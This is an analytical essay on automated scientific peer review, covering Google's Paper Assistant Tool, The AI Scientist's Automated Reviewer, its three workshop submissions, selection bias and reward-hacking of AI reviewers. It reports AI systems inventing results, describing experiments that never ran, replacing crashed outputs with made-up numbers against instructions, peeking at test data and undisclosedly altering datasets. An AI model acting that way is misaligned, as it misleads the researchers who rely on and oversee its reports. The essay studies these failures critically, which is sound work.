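Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) looks for mistakes in papers and suggests improvements, but it doesn't give scores or rankings. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler et al., 2026) explains that a model asked to check a long paper in one go tends to run out of room for the reasoning it needs. Asking it many times gives a person many more suspected errors to check. If each attempt lists ten possible errors and has a 10% chance of including the critical one, they would have to check about 100 to find it.

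PAT first divides the paper into sections by theme and spends more compute on the difficult ones. Separate agents then examine each section and can refer to the whole paper. A final agent combines their reports, removes duplicates and uses Google search to check for invented papers or theorems.

Jayaram and colleagues tested PAT on 26 mathematics and computer science papers from SPOT, the benchmark of errors that authors have acknowledged. The papers contained 29 errors in equations or proofs. PAT found 26 of them (90%), and a single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model PAT uses, found 16 (55%). The best result in the original SPOT study was 21%, but the grading in that study was stricter.

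The sample is small, and these were errors in mathematical reasoning, which a model can check from the text alone. The errors were also already public, so some of the success may come from the model having learned about them in training or from the search tool having found a retraction notice. Teo and colleagues turned off their own system's literature search on withdrawn papers for that reason. The comparison also has no figure for false alarms, which matter as much as detections to anyone who has to check the output.

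Authors' opinions give a rough idea of how often PAT raises false alarms. Google offered PAT to authors before they submitted papers to ICML and to STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, and PAT reviewed more than 4,700 submissions. Of the 733 ICML authors who answered a survey, 35% said it had found a substantial gap in their theory that took more than an hour to fix, and 31% ran new experiments because of its feedback. But only 65% said the feedback was mostly or entirely factual, as did 56% of 124 STOC authors. People who found the tool useful may have been more likely to answer.

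Conferences have started to use AI reviews before this kind of evidence has accumulated. AAAI, a large general AI conference, provided a clearly labelled AI review for each of the 22,977 submissions to the main track of its 2026 meeting (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*). The trial shows that AI reviews are affordable and practical to produce at this scale, but how many errors they catch depends on the model and on how the organisers use it.

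### What applies to the Automated Reviewer

The strong results above don't transfer to a reviewer built on o4-mini in 2025, because the choice of model has a large effect. When Teo and colleagues replaced the GPT model in LLM-Review, an older system, with Claude Sonnet 4, the system found considerably more of the planted errors. The new reading method then added another large gain. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are newer still, and the systems built on them could use images, code, web searches or many more rounds of checking.

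The instructions also affect how many good criticisms a model makes. In an automated version of Kim and colleagues' test, GPT-5.4 made 27% of the good criticisms that humans had made when it was limited to five criticisms, and 42% when it was allowed 15. With the higher limit, about 95% of its criticisms were still good. The Automated Reviewer's prompt has no such limit, but it is written for a general review and a verdict, with no instructions to recalculate percentages, compare the conclusion with the tables or work through a proof.

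The weaknesses are more likely to transfer. If the best models of late 2025 sometimes overlook a correction printed in the paper, o4-mini probably does too. It also has to work from text in which tables have lost much of their layout. Asking it five times offers limited protection. In Kim and colleagues' study, pairs of criticisms by different AI reviewers matched about six times as often as pairs by different human reviewers, even though the models came from three companies.

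When Teo and colleagues tested the 2024 design, it found at most about a fifth of the errors planted in main claims. This is the best available estimate for the current Automated Reviewer, but it is inexact because the design has changed. The current version has no example review or self-reflection, and it merges five reviews into its final verdict, so an error mentioned in only one of them might be left out.

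A direct test would be easy to run. The reviewer's code is public, and the benchmark's papers are all licensed for others to modify and share. Teo and colleagues spent about 50 cents per paper on the 2024 design. At that rate, testing the current version on all 1,164 altered papers would cost roughly $600.

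## Judging papers written by AI

Lu and colleagues validated the Automated Reviewer on conference submissions, presumably written by people, and then used it to grade papers by The AI Scientist. They compared it directly with human reviewers on only three AI-written papers, all workshop submissions. The program rejected all three with its usual prompt, but with a prompt adjusted for workshops it accepted only the paper that the human reviewers had favoured.

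That is weak evidence, because the team probably adjusted the prompt after learning the human scores, and picking one of the three papers at random would have succeeded a third of the time. The favoured paper also had a serious flaw, since it tested a neural network on problems from its training data. A larger study from outside the team found that AI and human reviewers gave AI-written papers broadly similar scores, but its AI reviewers could read the code.

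### Why AI-written papers may be different

Clear writing is probably a better sign of careful work in a human-written paper than in an AI-written one. A researcher who explains an experiment well has usually understood it, but a language model can write fluently about an experiment that failed, so a reviewer that rewards clarity may overrate the result. In Baumann and colleagues' study, rewriting papers with a language model raised AI reviewers' scores even though the rewriting added no new experiments.

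The papers can also contain errors that are rare in ordinary submissions. People who describe an experiment have usually run it, but Lu and colleagues found that The AI Scientist sometimes invented entire results. In its language-modelling experiments, it sometimes let a model see the text the model was supposed to predict, which made the results look far better than they were. Lu and colleagues advise readers to treat its papers as hints of ideas worth following up, and not to take them at face value. The Automated Reviewer has only the paper, so it can't follow that advice very far.

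A model may also rate text more highly when it resembles its own. The template-free AI Scientist writes its papers with a reasoning model such as OpenAI's o1, and another OpenAI model, o4-mini, reviews them.

Some of these errors could count against The AI Scientist. Its papers often have broken citations or repeated figures, and a reviewer could mark down a reasonable experiment because of them. A test is therefore needed to find the direction of any bias.

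### Three papers at a workshop

The team got permission from ICLR's leaders and the organisers of the ICBINB workshop to submit three AI-written papers that people had picked from a larger set. The workshop reviewed 43 papers. Its reviewers knew that three were AI-written but not which ones, and they could decline to review any paper that might be AI-written.

The most successful paper, "Compositional Regularization", was about teaching a neural network to handle new combinations of familiar parts. The AI Scientist trained a small network on sums such as 3+4, with a penalty for large changes in the network's internal state from one symbol to the next. The penalty was meant to help with sums the network hadn't seen, but it didn't. The paper reported this negative result, which suited a workshop on the limitations of deep learning.

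The second paper studied how wrong labels in training data affect a model's confidence in its answers. The third tested image classifiers that identify crop pests.

The team also reviewed the papers itself, scoring them once by workshop standards and once by conference standards. The table compares those scores and the workshop's published scores with the Automated Reviewer's verdicts.

| Paper | Workshop reviewers | Team, as a workshop paper | Team, as a conference paper | Automated Reviewer, usual prompt | Automated Reviewer, workshop prompt |
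|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional regularization | 6, 7, 6 | 5 | 4 | Reject | Accept |
| Label noise | 3, 3 | 3 | 2 | Reject | Reject |
| Pest detection | 3, 7, 4 | 3 | 2 | Reject | Reject |

The first paper's average score of 6.33 placed it in the top 45% of submissions, or about 19th of 43. The team withdrew it before a final decision, as agreed in advance. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) wrote in *The AI Scientist-v2* that the workshop would have accepted the paper if a person had written it. Sakana AI more cautiously noted that the organisers could in theory still have rejected it.

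The team concluded that one of the three papers met the standard for a workshop and none met the standard for a conference. Sakana AI suggested in its announcement that all three might qualify for a workshop. That is hard to reconcile with the team's scores, since it gave two of the papers a 3, or "reject", even by workshop standards.

The human scores are a noisy standard for judging the Automated Reviewer. One reviewer called the pest paper good and gave it a 7, while another gave it a 3, a clear rejection. One of the two published reviews of the successful paper gave it a 6 with a confidence of 2 out of 5. On the workshop's form, that confidence rating means the reviewer quite likely missed central parts of the paper.

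### The verdicts before and after recalibration

With its usual prompt, which describes a submission to a prestigious venue, the Automated Reviewer rated all three papers below conference standard, as did the team.

The reviewer's rejection of all three papers is also mildly reassuring, because it gives no sign that fluent AI-written text impressed the reviewer. The reviewer rejected only 48% of the papers that ICLR 2025 had rejected, so if it treated these three like ordinary rejected submissions, it had only about an 11% chance of rejecting them all. But the workshop limited papers to four pages, and a short paper with few experiments would look weak to any reviewer applying conference standards.

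The team then changed the prompt to describe a workshop, and the reviewer accepted only the first paper. Lu and colleagues report this result in one sentence, without the scores, the new wording or the number of versions they tried. These details matter because one added sentence greatly changed how strict the reviewer was in the builders' design tests.

They also don't say when they changed the prompt, but the available dates suggest it was after they knew the human scores. Sakana AI had announced those scores by 7 April 2025, and OpenAI didn't release o4-mini until 16 April. If the o4-mini reviewer gave the workshop verdicts, it did so after the team knew which paper had done well.

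It isn't certain whether the verdicts came before or after the human scores, because an earlier version of the reviewer could have produced them. Lu and colleagues attribute the verdicts to "the Automated Reviewer", which normally means the o4-mini version, but the same supplement uses that name for a review by the 2024 version.

The order matters because a team that already knew the right answer could have made the prompt more lenient until one paper passed, then stopped. The reviewer would then only need to rank the right paper first, which it would do a third of the time by guessing at random. This can happen without any intention to cheat, since a prompt that accepts the wrong paper looks like it needs more work.

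Fixing the prompt in advance would have made the test stronger, but three papers are too few for a strong test. Tossing a coin for each paper would get all three right one time in eight. A reviewer with the error rates that Lu and colleagues measured on the older ICLR papers would do so about one time in four. A perfect result on three papers therefore does little to distinguish such a reviewer from a coin toss.

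The choice may also have been easy, because the Automated Reviewer could have found the best of the three papers by picking the one that looked finished. The two rejected papers had question marks where citations should have been, and these marks would remain in the text the program extracts from a PDF. One workshop reviewer also described the label-noise paper as an unfinished draft.

Lu and colleagues made another, informal comparison on the template-based papers. After reading papers that The AI Scientist had written with four different models, they judged Claude 3.5 Sonnet's the best and GPT-4o's second best, and wrote that the Automated Reviewer's scores validated this. The scores do put Claude's papers first in all three research areas, but DeepSeek Coder's papers had slightly higher averages than GPT-4o's in two of the three (2.63 against 2.60, and 2.81 against 2.67).

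### A test set full of training examples

The accepted paper states that its 200 test sums were "not seen during training". The team examined the code and found that the program drew sums at random for the training and test sets without checking for repeats. The team generated the data ten times and reported that about 57% of the test set also appeared in the training set.

The true overlap was probably close to 100%. Each arithmetic expression consists of two numbers from 1 to 9 and an operator. The team's check used addition and multiplication, which allow only 9 × 9 × 2 = 162 different expressions, but the program drew 1,000 for training. The chance that a particular test expression never came up in those 1,000 draws is (161/162)<sup>1000</sup>, or about 0.2%.

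The 57% probably comes from counting repeated test sums only once. A random draw of 200 from 162 possible sums contains about 115 different ones on average, which is 57.5% of 200.

This undermines the paper's conclusion. The experiment was meant to test whether a penalty helps a network with combinations it has not seen, but the test contained almost no such combinations. It therefore couldn't establish that the penalty is useless, although that may well be true.

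Neither published workshop review mentions the overlap, and the Automated Reviewer had no access to the code. A very careful reader might have suspected the overlap, since the paper gives "3+4" and "7*2" as examples and there are few expressions that short. But the paper also refers to more complex expressions, so the reader couldn't have been sure.

Another problem was visible only in the code. The paper's equation applies the penalty to the network's hidden states, which carry information about the symbols read so far, but the code applies it to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each symbol before the network combines them. The penalty therefore only makes neighbouring symbols look more alike to the network. The workshop reviewer who gave the paper 7 praised the idea of "squeezing the hidden representations", which the experiment did not do.

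A third error was visible in the paper itself. According to an appendix, adding attention, a mechanism that lets a network focus on relevant parts of its input, made little difference. The figure beside it shows accuracy rising to 100% with attention, compared with about 84% for the basic network. When the team repeated the comparison with numbers from 10 to 19, the version with attention got 56% right and the basic network got none. The Automated Reviewer does not read figures, so it saw only the mistaken sentence.

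Yamada and colleagues summarised the workshop reviewers' view of the paper as "interesting and technically sound", but those reviewers had missed its main problem. If the Automated Reviewer agreed with them, its acceptance of the paper is some evidence that it can predict human scores, but also some evidence against relying on it to check the science.

### Experiments that never took place

The rejected papers contain errors that are hard to detect from the text alone. The label-noise paper states that temperature scaling, a standard way to correct an overconfident model, "provided limited improvements". The AI Scientist had written code for temperature scaling but never used it. The team thinks the system drew on its plans and code when writing the paper, without detecting that it hadn't run that part.

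One workshop reviewer complained, fairly, that the effect of temperature scaling was unclear, but seems to have assumed that the experiment was real and just poorly reported. The paper also claims consistent results on an additional set of images but shows no data for them.

The pest paper describes "multi-dataset training", which normally means training one model on several collections of images. When its code for this failed, The AI Scientist trained a separate model on each collection but kept the original description. One workshop reviewer found this unclear. Another, who gave the paper a 7, listed multi-dataset training among its useful strategies.

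Human reviewers caught enough other faults to reject both papers, and so did the Automated Reviewer. The risk is greater with a well-presented paper. If The AI Scientist had fixed the citations and written a plausible table for temperature scaling, a reviewer without the code would have had little reason to doubt it.

### A larger comparison with human reviewers

*MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) compared human and automated scores on a larger set of AI-written papers. AI systems wrote complete papers on research topics taken from machine-learning workshops. Two models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored each paper from 1 to 10 on clarity, novelty, soundness, significance and overall quality, and the researchers averaged the two models' scores. Ten experienced conference reviewers scored the papers on the same form, two per paper.

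The researchers compared the gap between AI and human scores with the gap between two human scores, and found no statistically significant difference on any of the five qualities. The AI judges were somewhat harsher than people on soundness, with an average score of 3.73 compared with 4.42, which is evidence against the idea that language models always overrate machine-written papers.

The result doesn't transfer easily to the Automated Reviewer. Chen and colleagues gave their AI judges the code along with each paper, and they say this is why the judges found more invented results than people did. Human reviewers had to rely on signs in the text, such as a reported score of 0.65 for random guessing, which should have scored about 0.5. The Automated Reviewer also has to rely on the text.

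The test was also lenient. A judge can stay close to human scores by giving every paper a similar low mark, even if it can't tell better papers from worse ones. A correlation between the two sets of scores would have been more informative. Failing to find a difference also doesn't show that there is none, which is true of the builders' own significance tests as well.

Averaging the two models' scores also hid a large disagreement between them. Across the three AI systems that wrote complete papers, the average soundness score was about 2.3 from Gemini, 5.2 from Claude and 4.42 from people. Either model alone would have matched people less closely than the two models' average did, and the Automated Reviewer uses only one model.

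The disagreement was more striking when Chen and colleagues tested the template-free AI Scientist. They ran it on ten topics, using o4-mini in every role, and compared its papers with those from their own system, MLR-Agent.

| Judge | AI Scientist, soundness | AI Scientist, overall | MLR-Agent, soundness | MLR-Agent, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.4 | 3.5 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
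| Average | 3.7 | 4.25 | 3.8 | 3.95 |

Gemini scored The AI Scientist's papers nearly three points higher than MLR-Agent's, while Claude scored MLR-Agent's more than two points higher. These gaps are unlikely to be due to chance, even with only ten papers from each system. Averaging the two judges' scores hides this disagreement and makes the systems look about equal. A comparison of AI research systems can therefore depend as much on the choice of reviewer as on the papers.

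Chen and colleagues also looked for invented content. The two models flagged suspected cases, and people checked the evidence. Almost all of The AI Scientist's ten papers contained both faked results and methods that it had described but not implemented. The count could be too low, because people checked only what the models had flagged. The builders' own runs may have produced less invented content, because they used stronger models for some of the work.

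Other systems often made up results too. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, which ran the experiments for MLR-Agent, produced made-up or placeholder results on eight of ten topics. Typically, a program crashed and the agent generated numbers to replace the missing results, even when its instructions forbade it.

The judges noticed at least some of this despite the good writing. They gave The AI Scientist's papers an average of about 6.6 for clarity but 3.7 for soundness. Reviewers with access to the code can evidently judge soundness separately from clarity. To learn whether the Automated Reviewer can do so without code, its builders could have it review these papers and compare its soundness scores with the human ones.

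### Do models prefer their own writing?

Chen and colleagues' scores allow a rough check for self-preference, because both judges also wrote papers. In one test, three models wrote up the same ten sets of experimental results. Each judge gave its own papers the highest overall score:

| Writer | Score from Gemini | Score from Claude |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 4.8 | 7.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.9 | 7.3 |
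| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.4 | 7.6 |

Gemini rated its own papers 0.5 points above Claude's, while Claude rated its own 0.3 points above Gemini's. These are small differences for ten papers whose scores varied by a point or more.

When the models carried out the whole project, from idea to paper, Claude still scored its own papers highest, at 5.9, compared with 5.7 for o4-mini's and 5.2 for Gemini's. But Gemini also scored Claude's papers highest, giving them 3.5 and its own only 2.3, so Claude's ranking need not reflect bias. Neither judge scored its own research ideas highest in a much larger sample covering 201 topics. Gemini gave its highest scores to ideas from DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, and Claude gave its highest to Gemini's.

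The benchmark therefore provides little evidence of a strong, general preference for one's own writing. A weak preference for a particular prose style could still exist, and it would be most likely to appear in the paper-writing test, because the experiments were the same for all three writers.

Neither judge was o4-mini, so these results are not direct evidence about the Automated Reviewer. To test it with the same design, several models could write up one set of experiments, and o4-mini and human reviewers could score the papers without knowing which model wrote each one. If o4-mini gave OpenAI's models a larger advantage than the human reviewers did, the difference would be an estimate of its bias. With human verdicts on about 100 papers, the team could also measure o4-mini's accuracy on AI-written work to within about nine percentage points, as long as they fixed the prompt before seeing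 those verdicts.

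## What it selects and what people selected

People, not the Automated Reviewer, chose the three papers that the team sent to the ICLR workshop. They kept 3 of 161 ideas, 3 of 30 experiment runs and 3 of 37 finished write-ups. Within The AI Scientist, other language models select which ideas and experiments to keep, and the team reports no experiment in which the Automated Reviewer's verdict determined what the system did next.

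They did plan such a role for it in 2024. Other teams have since built systems that use similar reviewers to guide revisions, and in one of them the guiding reviewer's scores rose almost twice as much as an independent reviewer's.

### How people chose the three papers

The team filtered at three points. It read the ideas and kept those that fitted the workshop's theme and were feasible for current language models. It dropped experiment runs if the code had errors, if the design didn't faithfully test the idea, or if the first two stages of the search produced no working result. It then checked the drafts for missing citations, figures that failed to display, unclear legends, repeated graphics and excess length.

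Lu and colleagues list how many candidates they had for each paper. They kept one from each group:

| Paper | Ideas | Experiment runs | Write-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional regularization (accepted) | 25 | 8 | 24 |
| Label noise | The same 25 | 6 | 7 |
| Pest detection | 136 | 16 | 6 |

People had more influence on the pest paper than on the others. The team wanted one paper on a practical application, so it changed the prompt to favour fields such as agriculture, finance and public health. It also picked several real-world datasets, including images of crop pests and chest X-rays, then chose the idea that suited the pest images.

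None of the listed criteria is a review score. According to the paper, Yamada, Lange and Hu selected the submissions by reading many of the generated papers and checking their code. Lange and Hu also worked on the Automated Reviewer, so they knew the tool well.

Lu and colleagues are too generous in describing the three selected papers as showing "conceptual soundness, experimental rigor, and professional presentation". The accepted paper tested its network on training examples, and the label-noise paper reported an experiment that never ran. Both rejected papers had question marks in place of citations, a fault the last filter was meant to catch.

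The successful paper may also have looked more finished because the team had 24 drafts of it to choose from, compared with seven and six for the others.

### Would the papers have existed anyway?

Lu and colleagues argue that the filtering didn't affect the papers themselves. They write that without it, the same papers "would still have been produced in their final form", along with others, at a greater total cost.

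This is a good defence of the claim that an AI system can write a paper that passes a workshop's review. One example is enough to establish that, and nobody edited this one. Choosing a draft is a smaller contribution than rewriting one. Lu and colleagues contrast their work with Carl and Zochi, two systems from the same period whose makers edited text or made figures by hand.

The argument doesn't work for a success rate, because one acceptance from three submissions is the rate for The AI Scientist and its human selectors together. If none of the 34 discarded write-ups would have passed, the rate for all 37 was about 3%. It could have been higher, because another draft of the successful paper might also have been accepted. The write-ups also came from only three ideas, so they were not 37 independent attempts.

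Human researchers also abandon weak ideas and drafts, and these aren't included in the workshop's 70% acceptance rate. But researchers decide for themselves what to discard, which the system didn't do here.

The "greater total cost" would also have been substantial. Without filters, the team would have had to develop all 161 ideas. With six experiment runs each, the fewest that any chosen idea had, they would have needed 966 runs. At Clune's estimate of about $140 a paper, those runs would have cost roughly $135,000, before any extra drafts.

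Someone would then have had to find the good papers among hundreds. The Automated Reviewer is the obvious choice for this, but with its usual prompt it would have selected none of the three. With the workshop prompt it would have selected the right one, and perhaps many of the discarded drafts as well. Lu and colleagues don't report its scores for those drafts. An easy and informative test would be to have it rank all 37 write-ups and compare its top choices with the team's.

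*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) includes a similar comparison for another system, which starts from a published paper and tries to improve on it. The system's makers chose papers by hand and also scored them with an AI reviewer called DeepReviewer. Their choices broadly agreed with the scores, but in one case they chose a paper that scored 6 when versions scoring 6.25 and 6.50 were available. Differences that small may be noise, so this is only weak evidence that the makers' criteria differed from DeepReviewer's.

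### The selectors inside the pipeline

The AI Scientist makes many choices before there is a paper to review, and different models make them from different evidence:

| Decision | Who decides | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Is the idea new? | The model that proposed it | Search results and abstracts |
| Which experiment should the system build on? | GPT-4o | Performance figures, training behaviour and plots |
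| Which result goes on to the next stage? | A language model acting as judge | The final experiments of that stage |
| Is the paper good enough? | The Automated Reviewer | The text of the paper |

The novelty check is lenient, at least in the 2024 version, although the model gets up to ten rounds of searching and is prompted to be "a harsh critic for novelty". The four models that Lu and colleagues tested in 2024 proposed 616 ideas and judged 515 (84%) to be new. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 95% of its own ideas and Llama 3.1 passed 70%. Since each model judged only its own ideas, Claude's may have been more novel, or it may have judged them less strictly.

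Programming failures removed more ideas than the novelty check did. Only 317 ideas got through their experiments, and 290 became complete papers. This selection favours ideas that are easy to code over interesting ones.

In the template-free version, GPT-4o also inspects each experiment's plots and marks the experiment as faulty if, for example, a label is missing or a graph is misleading. The prompt for finding problems in an experiment includes the instruction "Never criticize the lack of statistical rigor", because a later step checks results by repeating experiments with different random starting points. A branch can therefore be selected because of a lucky result before that check takes place.

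### Choosing the luckiest experiment

Selecting experiments by their results tends to exaggerate those results. Suppose five versions of a method all have a true accuracy of 80%, and chance moves each measured result by about 2 percentage points. The best of the five will have a measured accuracy of about 82.3% on average. If a paper reports only that version, the improvement it describes will be due to chance.

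Machine-learning researchers guard against this by dividing their data. They train on one part, use a second part (the validation data) to choose between versions, and save the test data for a single final measurement. If the test results influence the choice, they no longer give a fair estimate.

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) checked whether the template-free AI Scientist respects this rule. They invented a task that couldn't have been in any model's training data, in which the system had to work out a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting strings of coloured shapes. From each of 20 projects they took five candidate experiments, ranked from best to worst on every measure. They then reversed the test results, so that the candidate with the best training and validation results had the worst test result. The system's own selector chose from each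 set ten times in each condition.

| Rank on training and validation data | Chosen with original results | Chosen with test results reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 82% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8% | 1% |
| 3 | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 15% |
| 5 (worst) | 0% | 49% |

The selector picked the worst candidate almost half the time once that candidate's test result looked good. A selector that ignored the test data would have chosen the same way however the test results looked. A second system, Agent Laboratory, had a milder form of the same bias, and its rate of picking the worst candidate rose from 1% to 10%.

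The experiment shows that test results sway the selector, but not how much this inflates the results in a typical paper. Validation and test results usually agree, and when they do, the selector's choice is the same whichever it uses. Luo and colleagues also had to replace the model that writes the code because its developer had withdrawn the original, though the bias is in the selector.

They also found that The AI Scientist's choice of data could be skewed. When it had to pick four of 20 datasets knowing only their names, 18% of its choices came from the easiest group. When it also knew the best previous score on each, 47% did. In another test, it sometimes cut down the supplied data or made up its own. Some of those runs reported accuracies of 97% to 100% on a task where deliberately wrong labels should have capped accuracy at 70% or 80%, and the papers didn't always disclose the change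 to the data.

The Automated Reviewer is unlikely to notice any of this, because a paper seldom mentions the experiments its author left out. Luo and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small Google model, detailed instructions for spotting biased selection. Given only the paper, it flagged 32% of the projects that had the problem and 25% of those that didn't, which is barely better than guessing. With the logs and code, it flagged 67% of the projects that had the problem and 27% of those that didn't.

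### The archive that was meant to learn from reviews

In the 2024 design, the reviewer's scores would help determine what The AI Scientist studied next. The system would keep an archive of its ideas, and each new idea would vary or depart from earlier ones. Each finished paper's review would also be added to the archive, so the model could propose more ideas like those that had scored well.

The approach comes from evolutionary computing, in which a program makes many variants of a solution, keeps the better ones and varies those again. Here the language model generates the variants and the reviewer selects which ones to keep.

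In practice, the team skipped the reviews to save time, so this selection never happened. The model still had access to its earlier ideas and could avoid repeating them, but it had no reviews of the resulting papers.

Lu and colleagues reported that this shortcut caused no drop in quality "as measured by the average review score", but they gave no figures for the comparison. If the result is right, there are at least two possible explanations. The reviews may have contained little that would help a model choose a better idea, or the ideas may have improved in ways that the reviewer couldn't detect. Human scores for papers from both versions would help to tell which explanation is correct.

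The 2026 paper still places the Automated Reviewer at the end of the process and reports no test of the full loop. The published results therefore provide no evidence that the reviewer's feedback improves The AI Scientist's later work.

### How well would it work as a filter?

Suppose The AI Scientist writes 100 papers, of which 10 are good enough for a conference. With its error rates on the older ICLR papers, the Automated Reviewer would pass about 8 of the 10 good papers and about 40 of the 90 weak ones. Of the papers it passed, 17% would be good, compared with 10% of all 100.

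The result depends heavily on how many good papers there are to begin with. If *p* is the share of good papers, the share among those that pass is:

*p* × (1 − false negative rate) / [*p* × (1 − false negative rate) + (1 − *p*) × false positive rate]

| Case | Good papers passed | Weak papers passed | Good share of those passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 good in 100, error rates from 2017–2024 papers | 8 | 40 | 17% |
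| 10 good in 100, error rates from 2025 papers | 8 | 47 | 15% |
| 10 good in 100, told to reject when unsure | 6 | 16 | 27% |
| 1 good in 100, error rates from 2017–2024 papers | 1 | 45 | 2% |

Someone who read only the papers that passed would skip about half of the reading and miss about two of the ten good papers. That is useful when papers cost little to produce, but much less useful for choosing three to submit, because most papers that pass are still weak.

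These error rates come from conference papers, and some evidence suggests that the reviewer behaves differently on papers by The AI Scientist. For the 2026 paper, it scored about 270 papers from the template-based version, and the highest overall score was 5, or "borderline accept". It must have rejected nearly all of them, so its false positive rate on such papers was probably far below 45%. But many of those papers were obviously weak, and the rate may move towards the conference figure as the papers come to resemble ordinary submissions.

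Low scores also make papers hard to rank. The form allows only whole numbers, so if almost every paper gets a 2, 3 or 4, many will tie, and the scores won't show which of 20 papers with a 3 is the best.

Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for research by AI systems, used AI reviewers as a first filter. According to *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025), three models reviewed every submission, and the 79 papers with an average score of at least 4.0 went on to human experts. The experts didn't see the AI reviews, and the organisers used both the AI and human reviews to make the final decisions.

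The organisers had used past ICLR papers to adjust the AI reviewers' instructions and bring their scores closer to human ones. The models still differed greatly in strictness. GPT-5's scores averaged 2.30 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's averaged 4.23, so a cut-off of 4.0 would have been much harder to pass with GPT-5 alone than with Gemini alone. Since the experts reviewed only the papers that passed, the conference's results don't show how many good ones the filter removed.

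### Tuning a system to its judge

Every automated reviewer rewards some things other than quality, such as confident prose or a long list of datasets. This does limited harm while authors ignore the reviewer. Once a system works to raise its score, it will find whatever raises the score most easily, which may not be better research. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

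The mildest form of selection is to write many papers and keep the one with the highest score. If scores have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality and both follow bell curves, the top scorer of 24 papers will score about two standard deviations above average but be only about one standard deviation better than average, so selection helps, but less than the score suggests.

A reviewer's weaknesses matter more when papers are revised in response to its reviews. Vats, Sharma and colleagues (2026), who built a system that does this in *AppliedScientist*, compare its reviewer to a reward model, the program that scores a language model's answers during training. They warn that an unreliable reviewer could steer even a capable system towards the wrong goal.

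Their system took 30 papers submitted to ICLR, 25 rejected and 5 narrowly accepted. It revised each paper five times, and could change the code and run new experiments as well as edit the text. After each round, an AI reviewer with no memory of earlier versions wrote a new review to guide the next round. The team had a separate AI reviewer from Stanford score every version, without showing those scores to the system.

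| Reviewer | Original papers | Best revision of each paper | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer guiding the revisions | 5.37 | 6.53 | 1.16 |
| Stanford's reviewer | 5.50 | 6.15 | 0.65 |

Vats and colleagues conclude that the papers really improved, and the Stanford scores support this. But the gain in those independent scores was only a little over half the gain in the guiding reviewer's scores. Some of the difference may come from tuning the papers to the guiding reviewer, and some may reflect how widely each reviewer spreads its scores. Both gains are somewhat inflated because they use the highest-scoring version of each paper. No people scored the revised papers, so changes that only suit a preference shared by both AI reviewers would count as improvement.

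The system fixed 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution, such as missing comparisons, but only 2 of 18 weaknesses in the idea itself. This is fairly reassuring, because a system that had learned to satisfy its reviewer without improving the paper could have got past complaints about originality too. It also suggests that a reviewer at the end of the process can do little for a poor idea, which is the problem the 2024 archive was meant to address.

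Vats and colleagues also found that guided revision beat revision with the same general instructions every round. This comparison is weaker than it looks because only the guiding reviewer scored both groups; the Stanford reviewer didn't score the unguided papers. The guided system had read the guiding reviewer's complaints, so it had an advantage even if both groups did equally good research.

Training the writing model on the reviewer's scores gives the reviewer even more influence over the papers. Vats and colleagues describe an earlier system, CycleResearcher, that uses its reviewer's scores to pair better papers with worse ones, then trains the writing model to prefer the better ones. Any quirk in the reviewer's scoring can then affect how the model writes every later paper, including those the reviewer never scores.

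Editing the text alone seems to have a limited effect on AI reviewers' scores. Hatzel and colleagues found that superficial automated rewriting raised the overall AI score of 36% of papers. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026), two models rewrote papers in different styles without changing the reported science, and five models reviewed the results. A rewrite guided by a review did not consistently do better than an unguided second rewrite, and further rounds brought smaller gains. Low scores tended to rise and high ones to fall, as would happen by chance if the first scores were noisy. A system that can also choose its datasets, its experiments and which results to report has many more ways to raise its score than one that can only change the wording.

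In the published experiments, The AI Scientist neither trained on the Automated Reviewer's scores nor revised its papers in response to them, so it had no direct way to learn what the reviewer scores highly. Its builders could still have tuned it to the reviewer indirectly, by keeping the models and settings that scored best. Lu and colleagues chose the model for each role through small pilot runs, but they don't explain how they judged which was most effective.

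## Using its scores to measure progress

The Automated Reviewer gives higher scores to papers that The AI Scientist produces with newer language models, and to papers that draw on more experiments. The builders conclude that AI-written research is improving and will continue to. They are probably right about the direction, but the scores are a poor guide to how much the research has improved. Replacing the 2024 reviewer with the 2026 one lowered the average score for one set of papers by 0.85 points, which is nearly the same size as the gain of about 0.8 from running eight times as many experiments.

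### Newer models, higher scores

Lu and colleagues ran The AI Scientist with models ranging from GPT-4 (2023) to Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025). The Automated Reviewer scored the resulting papers, and the team plotted each model's average score against its release date. In a linear fit, release date accounts for about 52% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.517, P < 0.00001).

Each point in the chart is an average of very few papers. In the template-free mode it covers six papers, two for each of three ideas, and in the template-based mode it covers three, one per idea. The chart has 13 points for 11 models, because GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each appear twice, so the whole trend is based on between 39 and 78 papers. The template-free papers are also narrow in subject, since all of them used Waterbirds and CelebA, two image collections that researchers use to test whether a classifier relies on misleading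 cues, such as the background behind a bird.

The published P value, below 0.00001, can't come from those 13 averages, which would give about 0.006. With this R², a P value that low requires about 30 data points, so the team presumably counted individual papers or reviews. But release date differs only between models. Ten more papers by o3 would give a better estimate of o3's average, but they wouldn't show whether newer models in general do better. A P value of 0.006 is still good evidence of a trend, though much weaker than the published figure suggests.

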